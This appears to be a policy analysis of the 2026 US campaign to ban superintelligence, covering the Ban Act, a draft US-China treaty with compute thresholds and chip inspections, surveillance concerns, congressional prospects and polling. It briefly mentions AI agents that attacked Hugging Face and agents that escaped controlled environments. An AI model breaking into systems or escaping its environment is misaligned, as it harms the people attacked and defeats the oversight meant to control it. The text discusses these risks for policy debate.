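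Both men favour export controls. The Ban Act would make them part of American policy against superintelligence, and the data-centre bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March would apparently restrict sales of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. A country could regain access to American chips under that bill by passing such laws. But Bannon's quarantine would apply whatever China did about AI safety, so it gives China no reason to stop.

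Expelling researchers could also backfire. In 1955, the United States sent the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen back to China after he had spent five years under suspicion and partial house arrest. He then led the development of China's first ballistic missiles. Chinese researchers who left American AI companies would take their knowledge to China, whose progress Bannon wants to slow.

### Why this is more than a dispute about tactics

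Sanders and Bannon disagree about more than tactics. What counts as a working plan differs between the extinction argument and the nationalist argument, so evidence about which plan works better might not settle the matter.

On the extinction argument, a ban that binds only Americans would delay the danger only a little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. It estimates that if China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the American level, and nobody knows how far that level is from superintelligence. The six-month estimate may also be too short, because Chinese developers learn from American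 ones and would have less to learn from if the Americans stopped, but even doubling it would give a delay of only a year.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, uses the same fact to argue against any moratorium. "China will overlap us," he told CNN. Casar told Roll Call that some people in the technology industry also oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good reason to regulate the companies, but it doesn't answer the objection about China. The bill does more to answer it by requiring the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. If the United States stopped first, it could ask other countries to stop without hypocrisy, but it would lose a concession it could have offered in negotiations.

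On the nationalist argument, an international inspectorate has a drawback even if it works perfectly, because foreigners would help decide what Americans may build. A nationalist might accept that in return for American inspectors in China. Ronald Reagan made such a bargain in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a factory in Utah while Americans watched one in Russia. But anyone who thinks, as Bannon does, that China must have no contact with American AI could hardly let Chinese officials into American data centres.

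### A draft agreement with inspectors

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement the month after the Statement to show what the prohibition could look like in practice. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could admit others. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the rules, and each council member could veto the body's decisions.

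The vetoes partly answer Dean Ball's fear of a global authority with unchecked power, because neither China nor the United States could be outvoted. They also make it hard to tighten the rules. If the technical body's director found that a compute limit had become too high, he could lower it at once, but after 30 days either government could restore the old limit by refusing consent. France and Brazil would have no vote unless the council let them in, so people who care about every nation's self-government would have reason to object.

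*Limits on training.* The draft sorts training runs by compute. The times in the table are for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At realistic efficiency, each chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 reach 10^22 operations in about a week.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips | Existing models this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | None | Up to a week | AlphaFold 2 |
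| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report the run, use only approved methods, get permission | A week to two years | GPT-3, from 2020 |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from exemptions | More than two years | DeepSeek-V3, Apertus |

The upper limit is a tenth of the Ban Act's threshold for the pause, and would have stopped Switzerland's public model unless the technical body had exempted it. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because the same amount of compute produces more capable models over time. In the middle band, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the facility and approve the training in writing before it began.

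Scientists who fear extinction have the strongest reason to accept these limits. A nationalist who accepted them would be giving a Chinese official the power to stop an American company from training a model much weaker than those already on sale. Opponents of monopoly would object that companies could keep running models they had trained before the agreement, and could modify them using up to 10^23 operations, while no newcomer could legally train a model to match the leaders'. That comes close to the moat that Bannon accuses the companies of wanting. Unions would get protection from future systems but little from present ones, and the draft lists self-driving vehicles among its possible exemptions. Parents would get nothing that keeps existing chatbots away from children.

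*Monitoring of chips.* Within 120 days, every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Private owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would check that the chips were running old models, not training new ones. With today's methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so connecting them with slow cables would make cheating harder. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

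The chip supply chain makes enforcement easier than it sounds. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. The draft would normally let only countries that joined buy AI chips, which would give governments a reason to join. Bannon's quarantine would undermine this plan because a complete embargo would push China, which already has its own chip industry, to build a supply chain that no foreigner monitors.

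Chip monitoring is the part of enforcement that most of the coalition could accept. It is useful to scientists, puts the burden on large companies, and would help any government that later wanted to slow automation. Nationalists could accept it too if the inspectors in the United States were American, but China would probably not believe their reports.

The draft would also forbid research that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would ban funding, publishing and teaching such research, as well as designing more efficient AI chips. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific applications would stay legal.

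Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but necessary. If better methods kept cutting the compute needed for a given ability by about two thirds a year, after four years 16 chips could do in nine days what once took them two years. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually for home computers. A single discovery could make the limits obsolete much sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

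Few other members of the coalition need this rule. A union wants limits on how employers use AI and has little reason to care what a mathematician publishes. Advocates of public consent might oppose the rule, because voters can't judge a technology well if scientists aren't allowed to study it freely.

The coalition of governments would first respond to violators with diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, a government could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The draft treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove the violator's intent. Gathering the chips in known places would also make them easier to disable.

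The United States and China together could probably stop almost any third country from building superintelligence. But neither could safely attack the other's data centres, because both have nuclear weapons. The agreement would last between them only if each government believed that its own superintelligence would destroy it. In mid-2025, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, neither believed this strongly enough to stop.

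People who expect extinction by default can accept force as a last resort. Many religious opponents of superintelligence could not accept it so easily. The Catechism of the Catholic Church permits military defence only against damage that is "lasting, grave, and certain", and a data centre with a one in ten chance of leading to disaster does not meet the requirement of certainty. A nationalist might gladly disable a foreign data centre but would never agree that China may do the same in Texas.

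### Surveillance and liberty

One of the Declaration's five headings is "Human Agency and Liberty", and under it the signers ask for people to have power over their personal data. They were mainly thinking of AI companies, but a government that watches laboratories closely enough to enforce a ban will also collect information about people.

Monitoring chips raises the fewest difficulties. Very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI processors, and Americans already accept inspectors inside private businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses may not operate without an inspector on site.

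Monitoring training is more intrusive, because the international staff would have access to all the data a developer planned to use in the middle band. This data can include medical and banking records. The draft would have officials log each use and forbid copying, but the patients and bank customers would not have agreed to let foreign officials see their records.

The research ban is hardest to reconcile with the Declaration. Thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some of their organisations. Scientists who published a forbidden idea could face severe penalties.

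Civil libertarians object that governments tend to keep such powers and find new uses for them, and that this halt might last for decades. A list of people who understand AI would be useful to any government that wanted to intimidate its critics. The agreement would also give China, an authoritarian state, an international duty to watch its scientists.

American courts might not allow the research ban either. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether officials can treat an idea as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. Scher and colleagues also cite the old export rules on encryption as a precedent. Many civil libertarians consider those rules a mistake because they obstructed the technology that now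 protects people's bank details.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, and that if it obeyed nobody, everyone could die. Either outcome, in their view, would be worse than a system for tracking chips and researchers. They suggest giving inspectors narrow authority, making their work transparent and having several countries share control.

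The reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is 50 years away would be accepting surveillance now for a benefit that might never come. Scher and colleagues also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own citizens, but this will not reassure people who object to that surveillance too.

Their best point is that acting early would require less surveillance of people. While the dangerous step is training, inspectors can mostly watch machines. Once models exist that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research just by running, inspectors would also have to watch what people use them for, which could mean reading private conversations. A civil libertarian who expects governments to restrict AI eventually therefore has some reason to prefer early limits on chips. The research ban is still a problem,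 because the scientists' plan gradually fails without it, and a signer who takes the liberty clauses seriously may be unable to support the ban.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Sanders didn't get the treaty he wanted. On 22 September 2026, a week after the Assembly, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever won the race for superintelligence would win (Roll Call). He then received Xi in Washington, and on 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios). China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Since the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, the American name doesn't show that the two governments plan to discuss a ban.

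A US-China channel for reporting incidents could still be valuable. If American AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests that August. Scher and colleagues likewise suggest starting with measures that build confidence and leaving strict limits for later.

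In November Trump and Xi met again, in China. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, noted that this was not in any written statement from the talks. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that agreement. The new understanding covers more decisions but is vaguer, since an officer who simply approves whatever the computer recommends is still involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on machines under the pressure of war. The understanding also doesn't limit what either country may build.

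At a summit in Shenzhen during the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but added that the technology had "some bad elements" and that people had to watch it. This seems to rule out a global inspection agency while he is president. It may leave room for a deal between two powers in which each keeps a veto. A nationalist could defend that more easily than a United Nations agency.

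Some American politicians and campaigners want an agreement with China that falls short of a ban. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for one on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal with Xi but has not endorsed Sanders's ban. Sanders could treat either as a first step. Bannon would find both hard to accept, because he wants to curb exchanges of knowledge with China as well as sales of chips. If applied strictly, his quarantine would make even the incident channel hard to use, since officials can't explain what went wrong with an AI system without revealing something about how it works.

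## Which measures the members and the public have backed

Supporting a bill is better evidence of what the coalition's members want than signing the Statement, which commits nobody to anything, because a bill has a sponsor, a party and clauses that somebody will dislike. The Ban Act gave American members their first chance to support a federal prohibition of superintelligence, but few of the best-known members seem to have supported it.

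### Who supports the Ban Act

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios. The press has named three sponsors: Sanders, Casar and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who was one of the original House sponsors, according to The Standard. None is a Republican, although Republicans had spoken at the Pro-Human Assembly the week before.

The sponsors' two press releases name no outside supporters. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Associated Press received a separate statement listing experts and current employees of AI companies who support the bill. The employees' support is probably sincere, because they have something to lose by opposing their employers' main project.

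Some signers of the coalition's texts have reservations about the Ban Act. Steve Bannon signed both texts but doesn't want to halt American development, as the Act's pause would. The Alliance for Secure AI signed the Declaration, whose principles include the prohibition, but declined to support the Act, the first bill that would enact it. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary", according to Roll Call.

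Sanders quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a Senate speech on 2 December, as Yeni Şafak reported, but the quotations were about the danger and didn't mention his bill. Most of the Statement's famous signers, such as Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry, have no well-known position on the bill. Their silence is hard to interpret, because many signers aren't American and American charities can do only limited lobbying. Others may want the ban but dislike the pause, the new department or the prison sentences, none of which the Statement mentions.

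At least one group outside the coalition has campaigned for the bill. Food & Water Watch, an environmental organisation that isn't on the Declaration's list, has a petition titled *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The petition cites scientists who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10%, rather than objecting to the water and electricity that data centres use.

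### The bill's prospects after the midterms

The Ban Act went to one committee in each chamber in September 2026 and has not moved since. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that in the elections of 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 Senate majority. Sanders and Casar had already said that Democrats should make the bill a top priority if they retook the House and Senate, Common Dreams reported. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, Ansari called the day after the election for the pause and the ban to top the agenda. A user who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI-powered research might save his life.

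In his speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI "a national emergency". Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare one and that no vote followed the speech. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so Sanders must reintroduce his bill in January.

The new Democratic majorities are not large enough to pass the Ban Act without Republicans. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need four Republicans. President Trump is also very unlikely to sign it. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", though he uses the word for AI in general. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House.

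Democrats are not united either. Two possible presidential candidates, Governors Wes Moore and Gavin Newsom, responded to the issue in September with their own plans to regulate AI. Party leaders have not agreed who in Congress should handle it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, would not rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not taken a position, according to Lau and colleagues.

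Sanders is due to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, which will let him hold hearings on AI and jobs. He could get executives to testify within months, but his bill went to the Commerce Committee. Enacting the ban while Trump is president would take a major change of mind among Republicans.

### Measures that attracted both parties

Republicans have supported other restrictions on AI. The table compares four such measures with the Ban Act.

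| Measure | Supporters | Furthest stage | Would it stop companies from building more capable AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a federal moratorium on state AI laws | 99 of 100 senators | Adopted, July 2025 | No, though a state law might |
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal, Britt and others | Unanimous committee vote | No |
| S. 2938 | Hawley, Blumenthal, Blackburn | In committee | No, but it would require testing |
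| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer, Lawler | Introduced | No, its guidelines are voluntary |
| Ban Act | Sanders, Casar, Ansari | In committee | Yes |

*The vote on state laws.* In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied a similar moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender, but abandoned it because she thought it would still leave children and musicians unprotected. She then offered an amendment to remove the whole provision, which the Senate adopted by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

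Many future members of the coalition had opposed the moratorium, including Bannon, unions and child-safety groups. They didn't need to agree about AI, since a conservative could vote against it to protect states' rights and a progressive could do so to protect California's consumer laws. This is close to what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on an outcome but not on the reasons for it. It worked because the question was yes or no, so they didn't have to draft anything together.

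But senators opposed the moratorium less strongly than the 99–1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it once he saw that it had lost. The dispute also continued after the vote. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, with Katie Britt of Alabama among the co-sponsors. The bill would keep minors away from AI companions and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. Britt said parents had told her "devastating stories" about chatbots that isolated their children and talked to them about suicide, according to RSN's *Bernie Sanders Criticizes AI as ‘the Most Consequential Technology in Humanity’*. She also wanted companies to be criminally liable if their products encouraged suicide.

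The bill shows that Republicans will support an outright ban, even one with criminal penalties, when they can identify the victims and the product. The bill's main critics are civil libertarians, who object that a company can keep children out only by checking everyone's age, which usually means collecting identity documents from adults. In January 2026 the Senate also acted for other identifiable victims by passing a bill that would let people sue those who make sexually explicit deepfakes of them (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026*, 2026).

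Blackburn co-sponsored S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her position as a subcommittee chair might get the bill a hearing, but that industry opposition could still block it. The bill remained in committee, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* found that only one of the committee's 28 members had co-sponsored it.

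Support from both parties is not enough to pass a bill. S. 2938 is a much more modest bill than the Ban Act, but it has been stalled for longer. The two measures that made real progress dealt with harms that voters already recognised, or prevented Washington from overruling the states. Senators could support them without believing that superintelligence was coming, and neither measure required the leading laboratories to stop their main work.

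The Ban Act requires both a pause and a ban. It would also create a cabinet department, which many Republicans would resist whatever its purpose. S. 2938 avoids that problem by using an existing department. Sponsors who wanted Republican votes could probably drop the new department and give its work to an existing agency more easily than they could drop the pause or the ban. That would address the objections of Republicans who only oppose more bureaucracy, but it would not win over those who want American companies to keep building.

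Smaller steps also have support in both parties. On the day Sanders announced his bill, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. That month, ten House members from the two parties asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, ExecutiveGov reported. They cited agents that had escaped from controlled environments, so some Republicans do share the fear of losing control, which has so far led them to ask for oversight.

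### Votes about data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres in March 2026, six months before the Ban Act. Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that the purpose was to slow AI down and "give democracy a chance to catch up". The moratorium would last until Congress had made sure, among other things, that the companies shared their wealth with the public, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

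A national moratorium would slow the growth in computing power, and so might delay superintelligence. It would not stop anyone from using existing data centres to train a more powerful model. It might also lead companies to build abroad, which is presumably why Sanders would forbid exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections.

In November 2026, voters in several dozen communities decided whether to restrict data centres near them, and by both counts available most of the restrictions passed. Sanders told the Senate that 46 out of 47 communities (98%) had voted for a moratorium or other limits, and Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, gives the same figure. But Landes, relying on a count that Tom's Hardware had cited, reported that about 33 of roughly 45 measures passed (73%). Neither count is an official national tally, since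 local authorities run and certify these votes separately. The counts may include different measures, or the lower one may date from before all the results were in.

Landes and Tom's Hardware both report that voters were mainly worried about electricity bills and noise. A voter with those worries might be happy for a company to build the same data centre, and train the same model, two hundred miles away. Someone who fears superintelligence might still vote for a local data centre because it would pay for a new school.

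A vote to restrict a data centre is weak evidence that the voter wants superintelligence banned. Suppose that half the voters in a town want the ban, and that 80% of them vote for the restriction, as do 75% of the other half. Learning that someone voted for the restriction then raises the chance that she wants the ban from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.75), or about 52%. These percentages are invented, but a vote on any issue would be similarly weak evidence if both groups voted nearly alike. The towns that held these votes were also not typical, because a community usually holds one only after a developer has shown interest and the neighbours have organised.

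National surveys have a similar problem. Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their area. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 53% were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters gave "AI and data centers" a lot of weight in choosing a candidate, but the phrase combines two subjects, and voters could have been thinking of only one.

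Landes thinks the results give lawmakers leverage over where companies build and what they pay for power, but no mandate to regulate the most advanced models. That seems right, but enough local restrictions to make computing power scarcer can still serve the scientists' purpose, even if nobody who voted for them intended this.

### What pollsters have asked

The Future of Life Institute sponsored the surveys with the most direct questions about a ban. In the first, published in October 2025, it asked 2,000 American adults about "superhuman AI". About 64% thought nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The 64% combines supporters of a conditional ban with supporters of a permanent one, so it doesn't show which the public prefers.

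The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. Of these, 69% agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. Nine percent disagreed, and the remaining 22% did neither.

A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The Institute gives 4.7 because it weighted the answers to make the sample resemble the electorate. A simple random sample of about 435 people would have the same margin, by the usual formula of 0.98/√*n*. That is still precise enough to show that a large majority agreed, though the wording of the question matters more than the size of the sample.

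People tend to agree with statements that interviewers read to them. In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some Americans whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. They asked others whether social conditions were more to blame, and 57% agreed. Some of the Institute's 69% may likewise have agreed out of habit. At least 69% agreed with each of the other principles in its summary, and 85% agreed that humans should be able to override AI systems.

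The word "prohibit" may have had the opposite effect, lowering the opposition the Institute measured. In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them, though the policy is the same. If people still dislike the harsher word, the Institute might have measured even more opposition by asking whether to *allow* superintelligence.

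The Institute's question also mentioned no downsides to a ban. It left out the main arguments opponents would use in a campaign, that a ban might delay new medicines and that China might go ahead anyway. Supporters of a conditional ban could reply that the question did not describe the possible catastrophe either.

In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded to help the United States compete with China. The project had no obvious reason to want support for slowing down, so this result is more persuasive than the Institute's own.

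However, about four in five people in the same survey thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. People can consistently want both safety rules and a national lead, as Bannon does, but they would have to choose between the two if a ban let China overtake the United States. Accepting slower progress is also a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a complete halt.

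Every major motive in the coalition seems to have a large public following. When Reuters and Ipsos surveyed more than 4,400 American adults in August 2025, 77% worried that somebody would use AI to cause political chaos, and 71% worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently. About two thirds worried that people would give up human relationships for AI companions. A later Politico poll, which Giella cites, found that about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The pollsters didn't ask whether these worries made people want a ban.

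Distrust of the industry may be broader still. In a Quinnipiac poll that Sanders quoted in *The Wall Street Journal*, only 5% thought the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, and 74% wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. Sanders chose the figures to support his case, but they come from an independent university pollster.

*Party differences.* In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The Institute reports that 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters preferred its general vision of AI to a fast and lightly regulated one. That vision combined human control with child protection, privacy and liability, so voters could have chosen it for any of these. The Institute's summary doesn't break down the 69% by party.

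Agreement between the parties might not last if voters come to see the ban as a Democratic cause. Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) describes experiments that gave students a generous or a strict welfare policy and told them which party supported it. Liberal students favoured even the strict policy if Democrats backed it, and conservative students favoured even the generous one if Republicans did. Most didn't notice that the party had influenced them. Sanders makes the ban better known but may make it harder for a Republican to support, so the coalition has a practical reason to keep Bannon and the evangelicals prominent.

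In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, showing some of them headlines about catastrophe and others headlines about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Every group remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

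This is good news for a coalition with many motives, because its scientists and its parents can each seemingly raise public concern about their own issues without reducing concern about the other's. But Hoes and Gilardi measured worry just after people had read a headline. They didn't ask anyone to vote for a ban, and participants didn't hear the other side's reply.

### How much depends on the Future of Life Institute

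The Institute organised the Statement and the Declaration, chose the guests in New Orleans, held the Assembly in Washington and paid for the two polls on a ban. A sceptic could conclude that there is no real coalition, only one rich organisation that is good at introducing people to each other.

The Institute is rich. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu, worth about $665 million at the market price. Selling so many tokens would have pushed the price down, so the Institute got less cash than that, but still far more than most campaign groups ever have. It also gives grants to other organisations, and a group that hopes for one has a reason to sign what the Institute writes.

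However, much of the opposition to AI companies began without the Institute. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI a year before the Statement, and the Senate voted 99–1 on state laws almost four months before it. The AFL-CIO has its own members, dues and AI programme. Its president appeared with the leaders of three other unions at a press conference with Sanders in April 2026 (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). Two of those unions, the United Auto Workers and the National Education Association, are not on the Declaration's list of organisations. People also worried about their electricity bills without the Institute having to persuade them.

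Funding doesn't determine every group's position, either. The American Federation of Teachers signed the Declaration even though AI companies fund its training academy. A large donation may explain why people hear an argument, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is correct.

The sceptic has a stronger case about the demand to prohibit superintelligence. Garcia's lawsuit, the union press conference and the local votes were all about AI that companies already sell or buildings they want to put up. Unions and parents' groups usually leave superintelligence out of their own lists of demands. It appears mostly in texts that the Institute organised, or in those by groups, such as ControlAI, whose main concern is extinction.

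The Ban Act and Food & Water Watch's petition are the clearest exceptions to the ban's reliance on the Institute. Sanders would make the ban permanent, which neither of the Institute's texts requires, so he is evidently not just repeating its wording. Food & Water Watch paid for a petition supporting his bill, although it had not signed the Declaration. If unions, churches and parents' groups also start to campaign for the ban with their own money, it will depend less on the Institute.
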